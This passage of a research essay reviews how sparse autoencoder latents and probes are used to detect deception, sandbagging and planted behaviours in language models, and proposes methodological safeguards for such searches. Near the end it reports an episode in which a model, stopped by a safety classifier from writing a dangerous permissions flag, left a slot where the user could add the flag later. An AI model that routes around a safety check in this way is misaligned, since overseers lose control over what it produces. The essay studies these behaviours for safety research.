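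But a researcher can use descriptions this way without an SAE. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They trained deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. A language model described each of the first 100 components from its most extreme examples and rated how well the component would carry over to new situations. Restricting the probe to the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on false reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The study covers one model and one source of training data, and it doesn't compare the components with SAE latents.

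Single latents have also done poorly as detectors in recent work. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) used the same labelled texts to pick one latent and one existing coordinate of the model's activity for each class. The coordinates did better in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.18 AUC, although the settings cover only nine pairs of model and task. In a model that predicts protein structure, *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) found that the best latent for one structural element scored 0.51, against 0.82 for an ordinary probe. A probe that used all the latents together recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's performance in the same part of the model, so nearly all the information was still in the latents but was not concentrated in any one of them.

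Choosing latents may require little data. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a toxicity detector kept about 99% of its performance when the researchers chose its latents with a tenth of the labelled examples. But an ordinary probe might need just as few. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), Tyagi and Heimersheim trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, with one to ten positive examples. On an honesty benchmark, using 340 negatives instead of equal numbers of positives and negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.055. The extra negatives are useful for safety work because honest answers are plentiful, while verified lies may be scarce.

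The researcher's expectations also affect ordinary probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes performed. A single universal probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. Whoever builds a probe therefore has to guess which type of deception to expect. With a latent, the researcher can at least read the examples and may notice that the guess was wrong.

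### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues explain the mixed record of SAEs by distinguishing tasks that take a concept as input from tasks that produce one as output. SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods when the concept is an input, as in detecting a named concept or steering towards it. They have done well when the concept is an output, as in finding out which properties of a headline make people click on it. An output concept is unknown beforehand, but it need not be new or obscure. A researcher may be very familiar with surprise and still not know that it predicts clicks.

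They explain the losses by noting that a reconstruction contains less information than the activation it imitates, so a detector that uses latents starts at a disadvantage. An unreliable latent does less harm in discovery, because once it has suggested a concept, the researcher can look for that concept directly in the texts. For example, after Hoffend's comparison turned up the praise latent, someone could mark every response for praise and check whether praise is more common in concealment. Other researchers used latents to study which chatbot answers human raters preferred, and found that raters often preferred toxic ones.

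That kind of check is harder for a latent like the one for inner conflict, because an answer can look the same with or without conflict behind it. Safety searches therefore often have to rely on steering and ablation, where an unreliable latent is again a problem.

Some results don't fit the division. Jørgensen and Hansen steered quite successfully towards named topics with latents they had matched to tags, using a score that was higher for latents active on most texts with the tag and few others. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for known concepts too. They also mention the view that the most important problems involve known concepts. Monitoring a deployed model for lies would be an example.

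A more serious objection is that other methods can also make discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues initially thought latents were good at revealing misleading patterns and poor-quality data in their datasets, but then got similar results with simple baselines. The 56 models with planted behaviours are probably the most direct safety test so far, because the agents didn't know what to look for. The SAEs gave them little benefit. The protein study offers encouraging evidence from biology, citing related work in which labelled latents included a functional motif missing from a standard database.

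In the headline example, the researcher also chooses a target, clicks, and leaves only the explanation open. The equivalent in safety research is to choose a behaviour and ask which concepts lie behind it. The persona searches succeeded at this, so the position fits the evidence fairly well for that kind of search. It gives much less reason to expect that an SAE will reveal a harmful behaviour nobody thought to look for.

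### Safeguards and their costs

Writing down the criteria before the search takes almost no effort. They should include the prompts, the score, the cutoff, the range of steering strengths and the result that would count as a failure. Researchers already do parts of this when they apply one numerical limit to every candidate, such as the 10% limit on incoherent answers. Registering the whole plan in public, as medical researchers do for clinical trials, still seems to be only a proposal for latent searches. The main drawback of a plan is that it reduces flexibility. No plan would have mentioned the inner-conflict latent, so a researcher who followed one rigidly would have ignored it. A sensible compromise is to report unplanned finds as exploratory and then test them on new prompts.

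Automated searches usually hide the labels during ranking already, since neither activation differences nor attribution scores use them. Keeping the labels hidden until after the steering tests takes more work, because they can't be used to narrow the list. Vetter and colleagues would have had to steer with all 200 top latents for each subject. They instead steered with the latents they had picked by label plus a random sample of the rest, which takes much less work and gives some idea of what selecting by label missed.

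Repeating a search on shuffled groups shows what it would find by chance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this for their activation contrast. Vetter and colleagues used a similar test on their steering results, reassigning latents at random between the selected and random groups. The selected latents had produced 3.27 percentage points more misalignment than the random ones, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Dupre la Tour and Mossing showed the typical range of effects from random latents next to their own results.

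These tests check the numbers but not how the researcher interprets them. Running the whole process on shuffled groups, including the reading of labels, still seems to be only a proposal. Suppose a researcher finds 12 relevant-sounding latents in the real top 100 and an average of 9 in the shuffled versions. Only about three would then need an explanation. Someone would have to read several extra lists, ideally without knowing which one is real. Researchers could also repeat a safety search on one of the partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues propose as a check on new SAEs. Each of theirs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 processor.

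Researchers commonly test classifiers on held-out data. Kantamneni and colleagues chose between methods using validation data and reported results on separate test data, because picking the best of many SAEs on the test data could have made SAEs look better than they were. Held-out prompts for testing a latent should also differ from the original prompts in wording and format, as in the paraphrase tests that ruled out the supposed reasoning latents.

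This safeguard is hard to use when examples are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim set aside no validation data for their main results, reasoning that a researcher with a handful of misaligned examples couldn't spare any. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped their probes about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated text. A latent selected using generated text could have the same problem, so it needs testing on at least a few real cases.

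Reporting the rejected candidates requires little more than a longer appendix, and it lets readers better judge the selection method, because one working latent out of five is much stronger evidence for the method than one out of 500. It helps to admit that an example is cherry-picked, as Templeton and colleagues did with Kobe Bryant, but readers still can't tell how many other examples failed. Vetter and colleagues reported how many latents they selected and how many worked. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* reports every comparison.

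The last safeguard is to rate every component twice. Yoo and Skapars had a language model do this and kept only the components that got the top rating both times, which removes some noise but not the model's biases.

An episode from the training of Mythos Preview shows why it helps to check an interpretation of latents against a different kind of evidence. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed with the decision, then left a place in the script where the user could add the flag later. Latents for evasion and secrecy were active while it wrote this, which looked like deliberate concealment. But natural-language descriptions of the activations suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents reflected the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

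A blind reading by another person would be a stricter test, but it seems to be mostly a proposal so far. The researcher could give a second reader the raw examples for 30 candidate latents and 30 random ones, in mixed order and without the labels or the hypothesis. At ten minutes per latent, this would take ten hours. If the reader mentions deception no more often when describing the candidates than when describing the random latents, the original labels probably came more from the hypothesis than from the examples.
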